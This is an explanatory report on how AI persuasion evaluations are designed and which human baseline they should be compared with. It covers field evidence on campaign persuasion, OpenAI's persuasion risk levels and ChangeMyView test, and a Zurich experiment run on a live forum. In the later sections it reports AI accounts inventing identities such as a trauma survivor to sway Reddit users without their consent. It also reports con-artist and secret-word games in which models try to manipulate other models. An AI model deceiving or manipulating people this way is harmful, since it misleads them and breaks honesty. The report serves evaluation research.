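# What human baseline should AI persuasion evaluations be measured against

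## How persuasion experiments work and what can serve as a baseline

AI persuasion evaluations test how far an AI system can change what people believe or do. AI companies run them before releasing new models, while government institutes and university researchers run them to learn how the technology might affect elections, fundraising and public debate. All three groups often report the results as a comparison with people. This leaves open whether an AI that persuades better than a person is dangerous, and whether that person should be an online crowd worker, a champion debater or a professional fundraiser.

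In this report, persuasion means any deliberate attempt to change someone's opinions, beliefs or behaviour by communicating with them, as defined in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026). This includes both open argument from evidence and covert methods such as deception, although some developers treat harmful manipulation as a separate category of risk.

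### The standard experiment

Persuasion experiments are usually randomised controlled trials. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a project of the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, describes a typical one. Each persuadee reads a statement about British policy and rates their agreement with it from 0 to 100 on three questions, which the researchers average. Software then randomly assigns the persuadee to an AI that argues for the statement, a human who argues for it, or an AI that chats about something neutral. The two type to each other for up to ten turns, each made up of one message from the persuadee and one reply. Nobody tells persuadees whether their partner is a human or an AI. Afterwards, the persuadee rates the same statement again.

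Researchers assign participants at random because people who chose an AI partner might already be more willing to change their minds. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, in this and every other respect. The control group has a neutral chat because ratings drift even when nobody argues, as people think again or use the scale a little differently the second time. The control group does the same typing and rating, so researchers can measure the drift there and subtract it.

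Using a neutral chat as the control leaves two possible sources of bias. People who have just read ten minutes of argument for a policy can guess what the researchers hope to find and may answer accordingly, which is called a demand effect. People may also repeat their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide real persuasion. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear weapons that relied on repeated questions, reviews earlier work on both problems. In that work, telling respondents more about the hypotheses had little influence on the results, and designs with repeated questions produced estimates that were similar to those from designs without them, and more precise. Comparing an AI with a human persuader reduces the risk from demand effects further, because both groups hear an argument and can make the same guess.

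The result can also depend on how researchers handle dropouts and AI refusals. If bored persuadees abandon human partners more often than AI partners, the remaining groups are no longer comparable, so Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated their comparisons under pessimistic assumptions about who had left. Dementaviciute and colleagues, who study automated tests in which a second AI often plays the persuadee, count an AI system's refusal to argue as zero persuasion. This measures how persuasive the product is in ordinary use. Excluding refusals instead measures how persuasive the system is when it complies, which is closer to what a safety evaluator wants to know if a determined user could get around the refusal.

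### Effect sizes and their uncertainty

The persuasive effect is a subtraction:

persuasive effect = average rating after persuasion − average rating in the control group

In a hypothetical trial, three groups of 500 people each start with an average score of 48. At the end, the control group averages 50, the group that talked to humans averages 55, and the group that talked to the AI averages 60. Subtracting the control group's final average gives an effect of 5 points for the humans and 10 for the AI. The AI group rose by 12 points from its starting average, but 2 of those points don't count toward the AI's effect because the control group also rose by 2 without any persuasion.

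Researchers usually call these points percentage points (pp), a term with two meanings. On a 0 to 100 scale of agreement, 5 pp means the average rating moved by five units. Everyone may have moved by five, or one person in ten may have moved by fifty. On a yes/no measure such as voting intention, 5 pp means five more people in every hundred give the answer the persuader wanted. Converting the first kind of effect into the second requires knowing how many people were near the middle of the scale.

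To compare studies that use different scales, researchers can express effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure the typical spread of answers in a sample. If ratings in the invented trial have an SD of 25, the human effect is 5/25 = 0.2 SD and the AI effect is 10/25 = 0.4 SD. If the sample were less divided, with an SD of 10, the same changes would be 0.5 and 1.0 SD. Hedges' g is a version of this ratio with a small correction for sample size. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to pool experiments on the systems behind modern chatbots. Its g compares AI-written messages with human-written ones, so a value of zero would mean that the two persuade equally well, not that the AI failed to persuade.

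Every such estimate has sampling error. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the study. For a difference between two groups of size n with standard deviation s, the interval is roughly the difference plus or minus 1.96 × √(2s²/n). With s = 25 and n = 500, the margin is ±3.1 points, so the interval for the human effect of 5 points is 1.9 to 8.1.

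The first rating makes the estimate more precise, because people's later answers depend heavily on their earlier ones and a statistical model can remove that part of the variation. If the two ratings correlate at 0.8, the unexplained spread falls from 25 points to 15 and the interval shrinks to ±1.9. Hackenburg and colleagues fit a model of this kind, which also accounts for the issue, the number of conversations the persuadee has already had, and the individual persuader.

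### Effect, lead and percentile

Three quantities can stand behind the sentence "the AI is more persuasive than humans", and reports often slide from one to another.

The AI's effect against control is the 10 points in the invented trial. It measures how far opinion moved because the conversation took place.

The AI's lead over a human is 60 − 55 = 5 points. Subtracting the control group's score from both sides doesn't change the lead, because (60 − 50) − (55 − 50) is also 5. Without a control group, researchers can therefore tell which side did better, but not whether either side persuaded anybody.

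The AI's percentile among humans is the share of individual human persuaders it beats. This depends on how much human persuaders differ from one another, so it can't be calculated from the averages of 55 and 60 alone. If their individual effects follow a bell curve centered on 5 points with a standard deviation of 2 points, the AI's 10-point effect puts it above about 99% of them. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the AI beats about 84%.

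So the same three averages can support different conclusions. A campaign manager choosing between software and staff would look at the AI's lead over humans, while someone worried about how far public opinion moves in total would look at its effect. A rule that applied only to systems above the 95th percentile of humans would cover this AI in one case but not the other, even though it moved its audience equally far in both.

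These quantities can also give very different results. If the human average is 62, the AI scores 2 points below humans, but its effect is still 10 points. If the human average is 50.5 and the AI's is 51, the AI is "twice as persuasive as humans" with an effect of only one point. That one point could place the AI in the 99th percentile of human persuaders if they barely differ from one another.

Percentiles are also the hardest of the three to estimate. If 20 people conduct the 500 human conversations, each has only 25, and each person's score has a standard error of about 3 points. If the true spread between people is 2 points, chance varies the scores more than skill does, and ranking the raw scores would put the AI near the 92nd percentile when it belongs at the 99th. Hackenburg and colleagues handle this by estimating the spread between persuaders separately from the noise within each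 persuader's conversations.

The number of persuaders deserves as much attention as the number of conversations, because a small team also makes the AI's lead less certain. Twenty people are a small sample of human persuaders, however many conversations they hold. If the true spread between persuaders is 5 points, the interval around the AI's 5-point lead widens from 3.1–6.9 to about 2.1–7.9.

### Candidate comparators

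A human baseline also depends on which people are sampled. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for testing AI across many mental abilities, recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, doing the same task as the AI under the same conditions and with the same tools. It recommends a representative sample to cover the range of human ability, and sets the age and education requirements because many useful abilities mature only with adulthood and schooling.

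That answer is sensible for general ability but less convincing for persuasion, because the people who do most of the deliberate persuading are not a random sample of adults. Political parties and charities select and train their persuaders, and a party that adopts an AI system will use it to replace or supplement them.

Testing humans and AI under the same conditions can also put the humans at a disadvantage. Hackenburg and colleagues held every conversation in text and disabled copying and pasting so that no human could paste in AI-written replies. This keeps the comparison clean, but it also prevents humans from using prepared answers or being seen and heard, as a canvasser normally would be. A human baseline therefore describes particular people in a particular setting, and readers need to know both. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological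 knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how long they had and how their conditions differed from the AI's. It asks developers who use no human baseline to explain why and offer another point of reference. Persuasion studies could adopt these requirements almost unchanged, since none is specific to chemistry or biology.

The comparator need not be a person in a chat window at all. The main candidates suit different questions.

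| Comparator | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Lay people, such as online crowd workers | Does the AI persuade better than an ordinary person doing the same task? |
| Forum users | Does it argue better than people who debate in writing by choice? |
| Experts, such as champion debaters and professional canvassers | Could it outdo the people whom an organisation would hire? |
| Real campaigns | Does it move opinion more than the adverts, leaflets and visits that voters already receive? |
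| No AI | How much does it add to what someone could do without it? |
| Money spent | Does a given budget change more minds with AI than without? |

The first three rows concern skill within a conversation. Comparisons based on real campaigns and money also include reach (how many people a persuader can contact) and uptake (how many of them agree to talk).

### From a comparison to a threshold

AI companies use evaluations to decide when a system needs extra safeguards, and many define the trigger in advance as a capability threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its thresholds by tracing the main foreseeable routes from a model to severe harm and identifying the minimum abilities the model would need for them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) likewise ties its thresholds to a meaningful increase in the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths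 or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For the risks it tracks most closely, it requires a plausible causal pathway and harm that is "net new", meaning out of reach at that scale, for that actor or at that cost without frontier AI. That wording dates from April 2025, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026.

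A threshold in this sense is a claim about harm, so a finding that an AI is "more persuasive than a human" needs a further argument to connect that ranking to harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe what such an argument would involve in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A company or regulator first decides what likelihood and severity of a harm are acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which sets out the paths that lead to that harm, and uses it to find the level of ability at which the risk becomes too high. Koessler et al. argue that ability is an imperfect proxy for risk because the outcome also depends on how many people want to misuse the system, what resources they have and how well society has prepared.

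AI persuasion might swing a referendum through a series of steps. A group that wants a particular result gets access to a capable model, finds a way to reach voters, and keeps enough of them in the conversation. The voters' opinions move, the change lasts until polling day and affects how they vote, and the other side fails to respond in kind. A laboratory comparison with human persuaders provides evidence about whether opinions move, but little about the other steps.

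The threshold can still reasonably be set at human ability. Societies have long experience with human persuaders and have developed rules and habits for dealing with them. Skilled persuaders are also scarce, which limits how much anyone can use them. An AI more persuasive than the best of them would be outside that experience and might meet OpenAI's "net new" test.

A danger line set at the human baseline can be wrong in both directions. An AI with an effect of 2 points, well below the human 5 in the invented trial, could have a larger total effect than any team of humans if it held a million conversations. An AI with an effect of 10 points would be over the line even if it only gave smokers accurate reasons to quit. Exceeding the human baseline can serve as a warning that old assumptions about persuasion need checking, but it is an incomplete definition of danger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance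 Framework* sets out detailed risk tiers for cyberattacks and for weapons, but it still has none for harmful manipulation and describes its approach there as exploratory.

A threshold needs a rule for uncertain results. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish between checking whether the average estimate falls below the threshold and checking whether the upper end of the confidence interval does. If the threshold in the invented trial were 11 points, the AI's estimate of 10 would pass the first check, but its interval of 8.1 to 11.9 would fail the second. Raman and colleagues would then want a larger sample. They also favour a margin of safety and suggest setting some thresholds about halfway to expert human level, especially for models that anyone can download.

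They also warn about comparing new models with existing ones, which is cheaper than comparing them with people. If each new model only has to be no more than slightly riskier than the last, risk can rise without limit. For example, if five successive models each add 2 points of persuasive effect, the total increase is 10 points, but each comparison with the previous model would show only 2.

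## What human persuaders achieve in real campaigns

A threshold set at human ability depends on how persuasive people are, and much of the evidence comes from election campaigns. Political scientists measure persuasion with field experiments, in which a real campaign contacts some voters, chosen at random, and not others. Nearly all the studies below come from the United States. The estimated effect of an ordinary campaign contact is close to zero, although some kinds of human persuasion are considerably more effective.

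### Leaflets, phone calls and doorstep visits

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) tried to collect every public study that credibly isolated the effect of campaign contact or advertising on Americans' choice of candidate. They combined 40 field experiments in a meta-analysis, an average that gives more weight to more precise studies, and added nine studies of their own.

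Their main result concerns general elections, in which the parties' candidates run against each other. Based on the existing studies, their best guess was that campaign contact in the last two months before election day persuades about 1 voter in 800. The most optimistic figure they thought the evidence could support was 1 in 175. On a yes/no measure, those are effects of about 0.13 and 0.57 percentage points.

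Evidence on personal contact was thin. Only eight studies covered phone calls or visits that close to an election, and their average effect was −2 pp with a standard error of 1.7, which is compatible with a modest benefit or a substantial backfire. Kalla and Broockman therefore worked with Working America, a national organisation that sends canvassers to talk to voters at home. Working America recruited voters by post for online surveys on dozens of topics, so that they would not connect the surveys with a later visit. In the randomised studies, canvassers then used either a script about a candidate or an unrelated placebo script, and the researchers compared only people who had come to the door, to measure the effect on voters who had the conversation.

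With the new studies included, the average effect of personal contact within two months of a general election was 0.58 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.50 to 1.66). For mail, television and online adverts, it was 0.28 percentage points (−0.27 to 0.83).

Poor canvassing probably doesn't explain the small effects in general elections, because canvassing has worked in other kinds of election. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, where all the candidates belonged to the same party, Working America raised support for its candidate by about 11 percentage points, nearly three times the average in other primaries. Kalla and Broockman also found clear effects in ballot measure campaigns, in which people vote on a policy. They argue that most people vote by party in general elections, and that by the autumn voters have already heard whatever a canvasser could tell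 them.

The two sides cancelling each other out doesn't explain the null results either. An opposing campaign doesn't know which voters are in the treatment group, so it can't aim its replies at them alone.

One exception came before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, when an abortion rights group surveyed voters and then wrote only to those who shared its position, many of whom didn't know that the Republican senator often opposed it. The letters moved the vote by 3.9 percentage points. Few campaigns can copy this, because most voters don't answer surveys and few candidates disagree so much with their state's voters on such a familiar issue.

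### How quickly the effects fade

Studies do find that campaigns persuade people in general elections when the campaigns start early and the effect is measured immediately. The best-known example is *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011). In January 2006, Rick Perry's campaign for re-election as governor of Texas let researchers randomise when its adverts started and how often they ran. The experiment covered 18 media markets (areas served by the same stations) and used about $2 million of television and radio advertising. Pollsters interviewed about 1,000 registered voters a day and followed up a month after the television campaign ended.

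Perry's support rose by 4.73 pp in the week the television adverts aired. A week later the effect was −0.17 pp, according to J-PAL's summary, *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*. The first figure is for 1,000 gross rating points, according to a passage from the paper quoted by Washington Monthly (2012). That is equivalent to the average person in the market seeing the advert ten times. Radio adverts had no significant effect.

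Gerber and colleagues thought this pattern fitted priming, in which an advert temporarily brings favourable thoughts to mind. If the advert had instead changed viewers' overall impression of Perry in a lasting way, the effect should have continued after they forgot the advert. Washington Monthly also quotes a study of the 2000 presidential campaign by Seth Hill and three co-authors, who found that 50 to 75 percent of an advert's effect disappeared within a week and almost all of it within two.

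Kalla and Broockman found four studies that measured the effect of early persuasion both immediately and later. For three of these, they could also check whether the same method worked close to the election. The table gives the effects in percentage points of support for the candidate.

| Contact | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
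| Television, Texas governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate seat | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature | 5.8 | 1.9 | not measured |

Only the effects in the first column are statistically significant. The canvassing figures are approximate because Kalla and Broockman combined several questions about each candidate into an index and converted it to percentage points. Even so, a researcher who had measured only the immediate effect of early contact would have called all four campaigns persuasive. Most laboratory tests of AI persuasion also take their main measurement right after the conversation.

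### Adverts with a guaranteed audience

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested whether campaign adverts persuade people who pay attention to them. In each of 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign, a new representative sample of Americans from the polling company YouGov watched either one or two current campaign adverts or a placebo advert for car insurance, and answered questions straight afterwards. Altogether, the study tested 49 adverts in 59 experiments on 34,000 people.

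The adverts moved opinion of the targeted candidate in the direction the advertiser wanted by 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect on voting intention was 0.7 percentage points and was not statistically significant.

A small average could hide large effects on particular groups, so the researchers compared attack adverts with positive ones, Democrats with Republicans and independents, closely contested states with safe ones, and the primaries with the general election. The effects differed little in any of these comparisons. Weekly estimates varied, but by no more than sampling error would produce.

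That variation makes it risky to take a human baseline from a single study. The *Errata*, which changes none of the conclusions, gives the largest positive weekly estimate as 0.432 points. An evaluator who used that week's estimate would have set the human baseline almost nine times too high.

The results were similar when voters saw adverts in ordinary life. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised which voting precincts received a set of online adverts, which appeared more than 1.1 million times. They estimated a small effect on the Democratic vote share, with reasonably high precision.

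### Conversations with a lasting effect

The strongest evidence for lasting human persuasion comes from deep canvassing, a longer kind of doorstep conversation. Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested it in Miami, where the county had recently banned discrimination against transgender people and local campaigners feared a backlash. The researchers mailed invitations to 68,378 registered voters and enrolled 1,825 of them in a series of surveys that appeared unrelated to the canvassing. They randomly assigned half to a conversation about transgender people and half to one about recycling. Across both groups, 501 people came to the door.

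The 56 canvassers were volunteers and staff from two LGBT organisations, and some had never canvassed before. They asked each voter's opinion, showed a video with arguments on both sides, and invited the voter to describe a time when other people had judged them for being different. They then suggested that this experience could help the voter understand what transgender people go through. The conversation took about ten minutes.

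Voters who had this conversation rated transgender people about 10 points more warmly on a feeling thermometer, which usually runs from 0 to 100. They remained more accepting in follow-up surveys three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months later.

The effect on support for the anti-discrimination law didn't appear in the first two follow-up surveys. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know the word "transgender", so they added a definition to the question from the six-week survey onwards. In that survey, the canvassed group was 0.36 points more supportive on a scale from −3 to +3, or 6 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The gap was 0.40 immediately after everyone watched an advert attacking such laws, and 0.30 at three months, although these last two results are significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction.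 The change to the question is a reason for some caution about the law result, but it doesn't affect the finding on prejudice.

The trial also mattered because *Science* had retracted an earlier article about canvassing by one of the same organisations. Later trials confirmed that deep canvassing can work but found smaller effects. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) reports three field experiments in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. In the first, conversations that used only arguments had no effect. When voter and canvasser also shared relevant experiences without judgment, the effect was 0.08 SD and lasted at least four months. The effects in the other two experiments were 0.08 and 0.04 SD. On a yes/no question that splits people evenly, 0.08 SD is about 4 percentage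 points.

It remained unclear which part of the conversation changed voters' minds. The Miami canvassers had mainly asked voters to imagine another person's position by recalling their own experiences. Earlier trials had combined this with two other uses of stories, and Kalla and Broockman (2023) separated the three in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* Their evidence favoured "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experiences of someone from the group in question. If they are right, lasting persuasion, at least on prejudice, may depend less on debating skill than on having the right story to tell.

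### Why survey experiments find larger effects

In a survey experiment, participants read or watch a message as part of a questionnaire. These experiments often find much more persuasion than campaigns achieve.

Participants have to pay attention. In the advert experiments, more than nine in ten people who were shown a campaign advert remembered seeing one. A leaflet may be thrown away unread, and only about a quarter of the voters enrolled in the Miami study came to the door. But inattention can't explain the weak results of ordinary canvassing, because Kalla and Broockman counted only people who had spoken to a canvasser.

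Researchers also tend to measure opinions before any change has had time to fade. A study that ended in the week the Texas adverts aired would have found a large effect.

The subject matters at least as much. Survey experiments often concern policies on which people have no firm view, while campaigns mostly try to change a choice between two well-known parties. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that opinion articles shifted readers' policy views by about 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, and that the shift lasted at least a month. This is about 8 points on a 0 to 100 scale, compared with 1.2 for the presidential adverts. Both studies guaranteed an audience, so attention alone can't explain the gap. The subject may not explain all of it either, because the articles probably contained more new information than a short advert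 and the samples were different.

Finally, a survey experiment usually presents one side of an argument. Voters in a general election hear both sides for months, and each new message competes with everything they have already heard. The effect of deep canvassing may hold up against opposing messages, since it survived an attack advert, but participants in that test saw the advert only once and did not face a full opposing campaign.

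The AI trial by Hackenburg and colleagues also has most of these features. Its human persuaders had the same advantages as the AI, so comparing the two within the trial is fair. It would be unfair to compare the AI's laboratory effect with the 0.58 pp that canvassers achieve in the field.

### How high a bar human persuasion sets

If a typical campaign contact persuades 1 voter in 800, being more persuasive than a human campaigner is a low bar. An AI system could be eight times as effective and still persuade only 1 voter in 100, so an evaluation that uses campaigners as its baseline should report the difference in percentage points.

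A baseline that is low in percentage points may still be hard to beat. Working America's results varied from 11 percentage points in a primary to almost nothing in a general election, which suggests that the contest mattered more than the persuader's skill. An AI system might face the same resistance. One that reliably moved presidential votes by 2 points in late October would do something human campaigns almost never manage, and would deserve more concern than one that moved opinions on an obscure regulation by 10 points. A human baseline therefore needs to specify the kind of decision, its timing, and who is doing the persuading.

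Deep canvassing is a more demanding baseline. *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the in-person version the "gold standard" for durable attitude change on polarising topics and uses it as the benchmark for an automated version. In-person canvassing is also expensive per person reached. The 56 canvassers in Miami averaged about nine conversations each, including those about recycling, and each conversation required a trained person to find somebody at home.

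Many political scientists would object to treating small effects as negligible. Coppock said in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), a Yale University news release, that the effects in his advert experiments could decide a close election. Gordon and Hartmann (2013) estimated that, without advertising, three states would have gone to the other candidate in the 2000 presidential election. Their estimate comes from statistical modelling of county votes rather than a randomised trial, but it covers whole campaigns' advertising. Most field experiments measure only the effect of one more contact, and Kalla and Broockman accept that many effects too small to detect could add up.

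The arithmetic supports the objection. A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. George W. Bush won Florida and the presidency by 537 votes in 2000, so 269 switches would have reversed the result. That would have taken about 215,000 conversations at a rate of one switch per 800 conversations, or about 47,000 at one per 175.

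This assumes that the true effect is small rather than zero, which the field experiments can't establish. For an evenly divided electorate, an experiment would need about 1.2 million people in each group to shrink the margin of error to 1 in 800. Even if earlier answers predicted later ones as well as in the invented trial, it would need more than 400,000 in each group. An AI system with an effect of that size would pass any realistic test as harmless, whether or not it could swing a close election.

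## OpenAI's risk levels and the comparison with Reddit users

From December 2023 to April 2025, OpenAI judged how dangerous its models' persuasive abilities were by comparing them with those of humans. The first version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023) tracked four catastrophic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models that act autonomously, and persuasion. Each risk had four levels. OpenAI could release a model only if the risk was Medium or lower after safeguards, and keep developing it only if the risk was High or lower.

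| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | What OpenAI expected to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Little, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | Like "typical human-written content", such as a newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a random person | Help for biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and scams |
| High | Like "a country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
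| Critical | Able to "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets |

OpenAI justified these levels by the cost of producing persuasive content. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, but a model can produce persuasive content up to its own level of ability for almost nothing. OpenAI compared a Medium model to a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce.

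If AI persuasion is dangerous because it is cheap, a scale of how well models persuade measures only part of the danger. A very cheap model that persuaded no better than an ordinary campaign contact could still hold the roughly 215,000 conversations needed to reverse a result like Florida's in 2000, provided enough voters agreed to talk. A model rated Medium could therefore affect an election in a way that OpenAI expected only from one rated High.

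The two upper levels are also very hard to test. A "country-wide change agent" presumably means someone like a national leader or the head of a mass movement. Researchers can't randomly assign half a country to live without such a person, and much of their influence comes from fame, office and followers, which a chat window can't reproduce. The Critical level has no human comparator and depends instead on how many people give in. Testing it directly would mean trying to make volunteers act against their own interests. OpenAI acknowledged that its thresholds were speculative and expected to refine them.

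### The ChangeMyView test

OpenAI placed its models on this scale by comparing them with users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about 4 million members. People post an opinion and their reasons for it, and other users try to talk them out of it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta".

OpenAI described its test in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. According to the *o3-mini system card* (2025), OpenAI collected posts and human replies from the forum, then prompted its models to write their own replies. Human evaluators read a post with either a human or an AI reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI gathered 3,000 grades and reported the result as a percentile, defined as the probability that a random AI reply gets a higher grade than a random human one.

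The scores are dated, since the models are from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, gives a slightly lower figure for GPT-4o, about the 78th percentile, from the earlier system card for o1. OpenAI's *deep research system card* (2025) reports a score in the same range for deep research, an agent that writes long reports. OpenAI said that clearly superhuman performance would be well above the 95th percentile, and it rated both o3-mini and deep research Medium risk.

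### What the percentile measured

The human baseline in this test came from forum users, who choose whether to reply, which posts to answer and how much effort to make. They were neither a sample of the general public nor a group of experts. It is also unclear how good the sampled replies were, because OpenAI called them "existing persuasive human responses", which could mean replies that tried to persuade or replies that succeeded. Those would be very different baselines, since researchers who later studied the forum found that only about 3% of direct replies to a post earned a delta.

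The evaluators judged the arguments but did not report whether their own opinions had changed. Someone who already agrees with a reply may grade it highly even though it hasn't changed their mind. The test had no control group and didn't record opinions before and after evaluators read the replies, so it couldn't measure persuasive effect the way a randomised trial does. It also covered only single written replies, while OpenAI's levels applied to interactive content too.

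The word "percentile" is misleading here as well. OpenAI's figure is the AI's chance of winning a single comparison, not the share of human replies that its average reply beats. If human and AI grades follow bell curves with the same spread, an AI that wins 80% of comparisons has an average grade about 1.2 standard deviations above the human average, which beats 88% of human replies. With a 90% win rate, its average grade beats more than 96%. A model at the top of OpenAI's reported range could therefore already have been past the 95th percentile in the ordinary sense.

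Neither version of the figure shows the size of the AI's lead. Depending on how widely the grades vary, an 80% win rate could mean a lead of 1.2 points on the five-point scale or only a quarter of a point. OpenAI concluded that o3-mini did not outperform top human writers, but it had compared the model with Reddit replies. Only later trials with champion debaters tested AI systems against experts directly.

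OpenAI soon stopped reporting the human comparison. Its *GPT-4.5 system card* (2025) omits the ChangeMyView test and keeps only two games between AI models. In one, a model plays a con artist who tries to get money from GPT-4o, which plays someone who has just received $100. GPT-4.5 got a payment most often, in 57% of games, partly by asking for as little as $2 or $3. Deep research took the largest share of the money, 21%, so which model is most persuasive depends on what the evaluator counts. In the other game, a model tries to trick GPT-4o into saying a secret word, and GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 Medium based on these tests, which included no human writing, although it had defined that level by comparison with human writing.

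By then, OpenAI was openly reconsidering its approach. In the deep research card, it argued that the agent was too slow and used too much computing power to suit mass persuasion. It also said that real-world risk depends on how content is personalised, distributed and presented over time, and that the influence operations it had detected often used repeated exposure or emotional reliance. The ChangeMyView percentile does not measure any of these factors.

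### The Zurich experiment on the live forum

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly tested AI on the real forum. Their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that they randomly assigned new posts to three versions of an AI system. One version saw only the post. Another also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from the poster's Reddit history. The third used a copy of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on replies awarded deltas. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies and an AI judge picked the best one in a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account then posted it, usually after a delay of about 15 minutes.

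The researchers ranked the AI against users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. Their "experts" were users in this group who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

| Author of the reply | Replies that won a delta | AI's percentile among users | AI's percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with personal details | 18% | 99th | 98th |
| AI with the post only | 17% | 98th | 96th |
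| AI trained on winning replies | 9% | 88th | 75th |
| Human users | 3% | | |

The researchers wrote that the best of these results approached thresholds that experts associate with existential risk from AI. Yet even the best-performing version won a delta in fewer than one in five attempts, on a forum where people ask others to challenge their views. A delta may mark only a small change of mind.

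Linch compares the AI's 98th percentile in the Zurich study with the 78th that GPT-4o scored in OpenAI's test, and takes the gap as a sign that OpenAI's test understated what the models could do. But part of the gap comes from how the two percentiles were calculated. The Zurich researchers ranked the AI's average success rate among the success rates of individual users, while OpenAI counted wins between single replies. If grades follow the bell curves described above, a 78% chance of winning puts the average AI reply above 86% of human replies. The AI would rank higher still among users' averages, because averages vary less than single replies.

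The Zurich comparison with humans was also only partly controlled. The researchers randomly assigned which version of the AI answered each post, but human users chose which posts to answer, and the 3% human success rate includes hurried replies as well as careful ones. The researchers also excluded posts that were later deleted, which left 478 out of 1,061. These exclusions probably don't explain the AI's lead. If the three groups were of similar size, the AI earned a delta on about 70 of the remaining posts. Even if it had earned none on the excluded posts, it would have succeeded on 6.6% of all posts, more than twice the human rate.

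Lying is a more serious problem for the comparison. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the AI's comments, which the forum's moderators released after the experiment, and found that the AI claimed an identity for itself in 43% of them, such as a profession, a nationality or the experience of surviving a trauma. The software developer Simon Willison doubted that the experiment was a credible comparison between AI and humans. A writer who is free to invent personal stories might be more persuasive than one who sticks to the truth, whether the writer is a human or an AI.

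Linch argues that the unfairness makes the experiment more realistic, because people who use AI for harmful persuasion won't play fair either. That is a good reason to allow deception in a safety test, but it doesn't answer Willison's objection, since human propagandists can lie too. Showing that AI persuades better under those conditions would require comparing it with humans who are equally free to make things up.

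### The ethical objections

The people the AI tried to persuade had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and the forum's rules banned AI-written comments. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment ended.

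The researchers apologised for breaking the rules, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. They said they had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it. The university's ethics committee had approved the project. After the moderators complained, the university issued the lead researcher a formal warning but defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal.

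Critics rejected that assessment. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that the forum's members could no longer trust that they were arguing with people. Reddit made formal legal demands against the researchers, according to an update to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* (2025).

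The moderators contrasted the experiment with OpenAI's test, which used a downloaded copy of the forum's posts and didn't experiment on anyone without consent. However, OpenAI's test measured grades for persuasiveness rather than whether people changed their minds. A randomised trial with volunteers, like the one by Hackenburg and colleagues, can measure changed minds with consent, although its participants know they are in a study.

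### The removal of persuasion in April 2025

By spring 2025, the Medium level no longer distinguished new models from one another. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz recalled that he had rated GPT-4 Turbo, a model from November 2023, as Low on persuasion. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models had reached Medium, and Mowshowitz thought that every decent model would be at least Medium from then on. Reaching Medium had no practical consequence, because OpenAI's rules allowed it to release Medium models.

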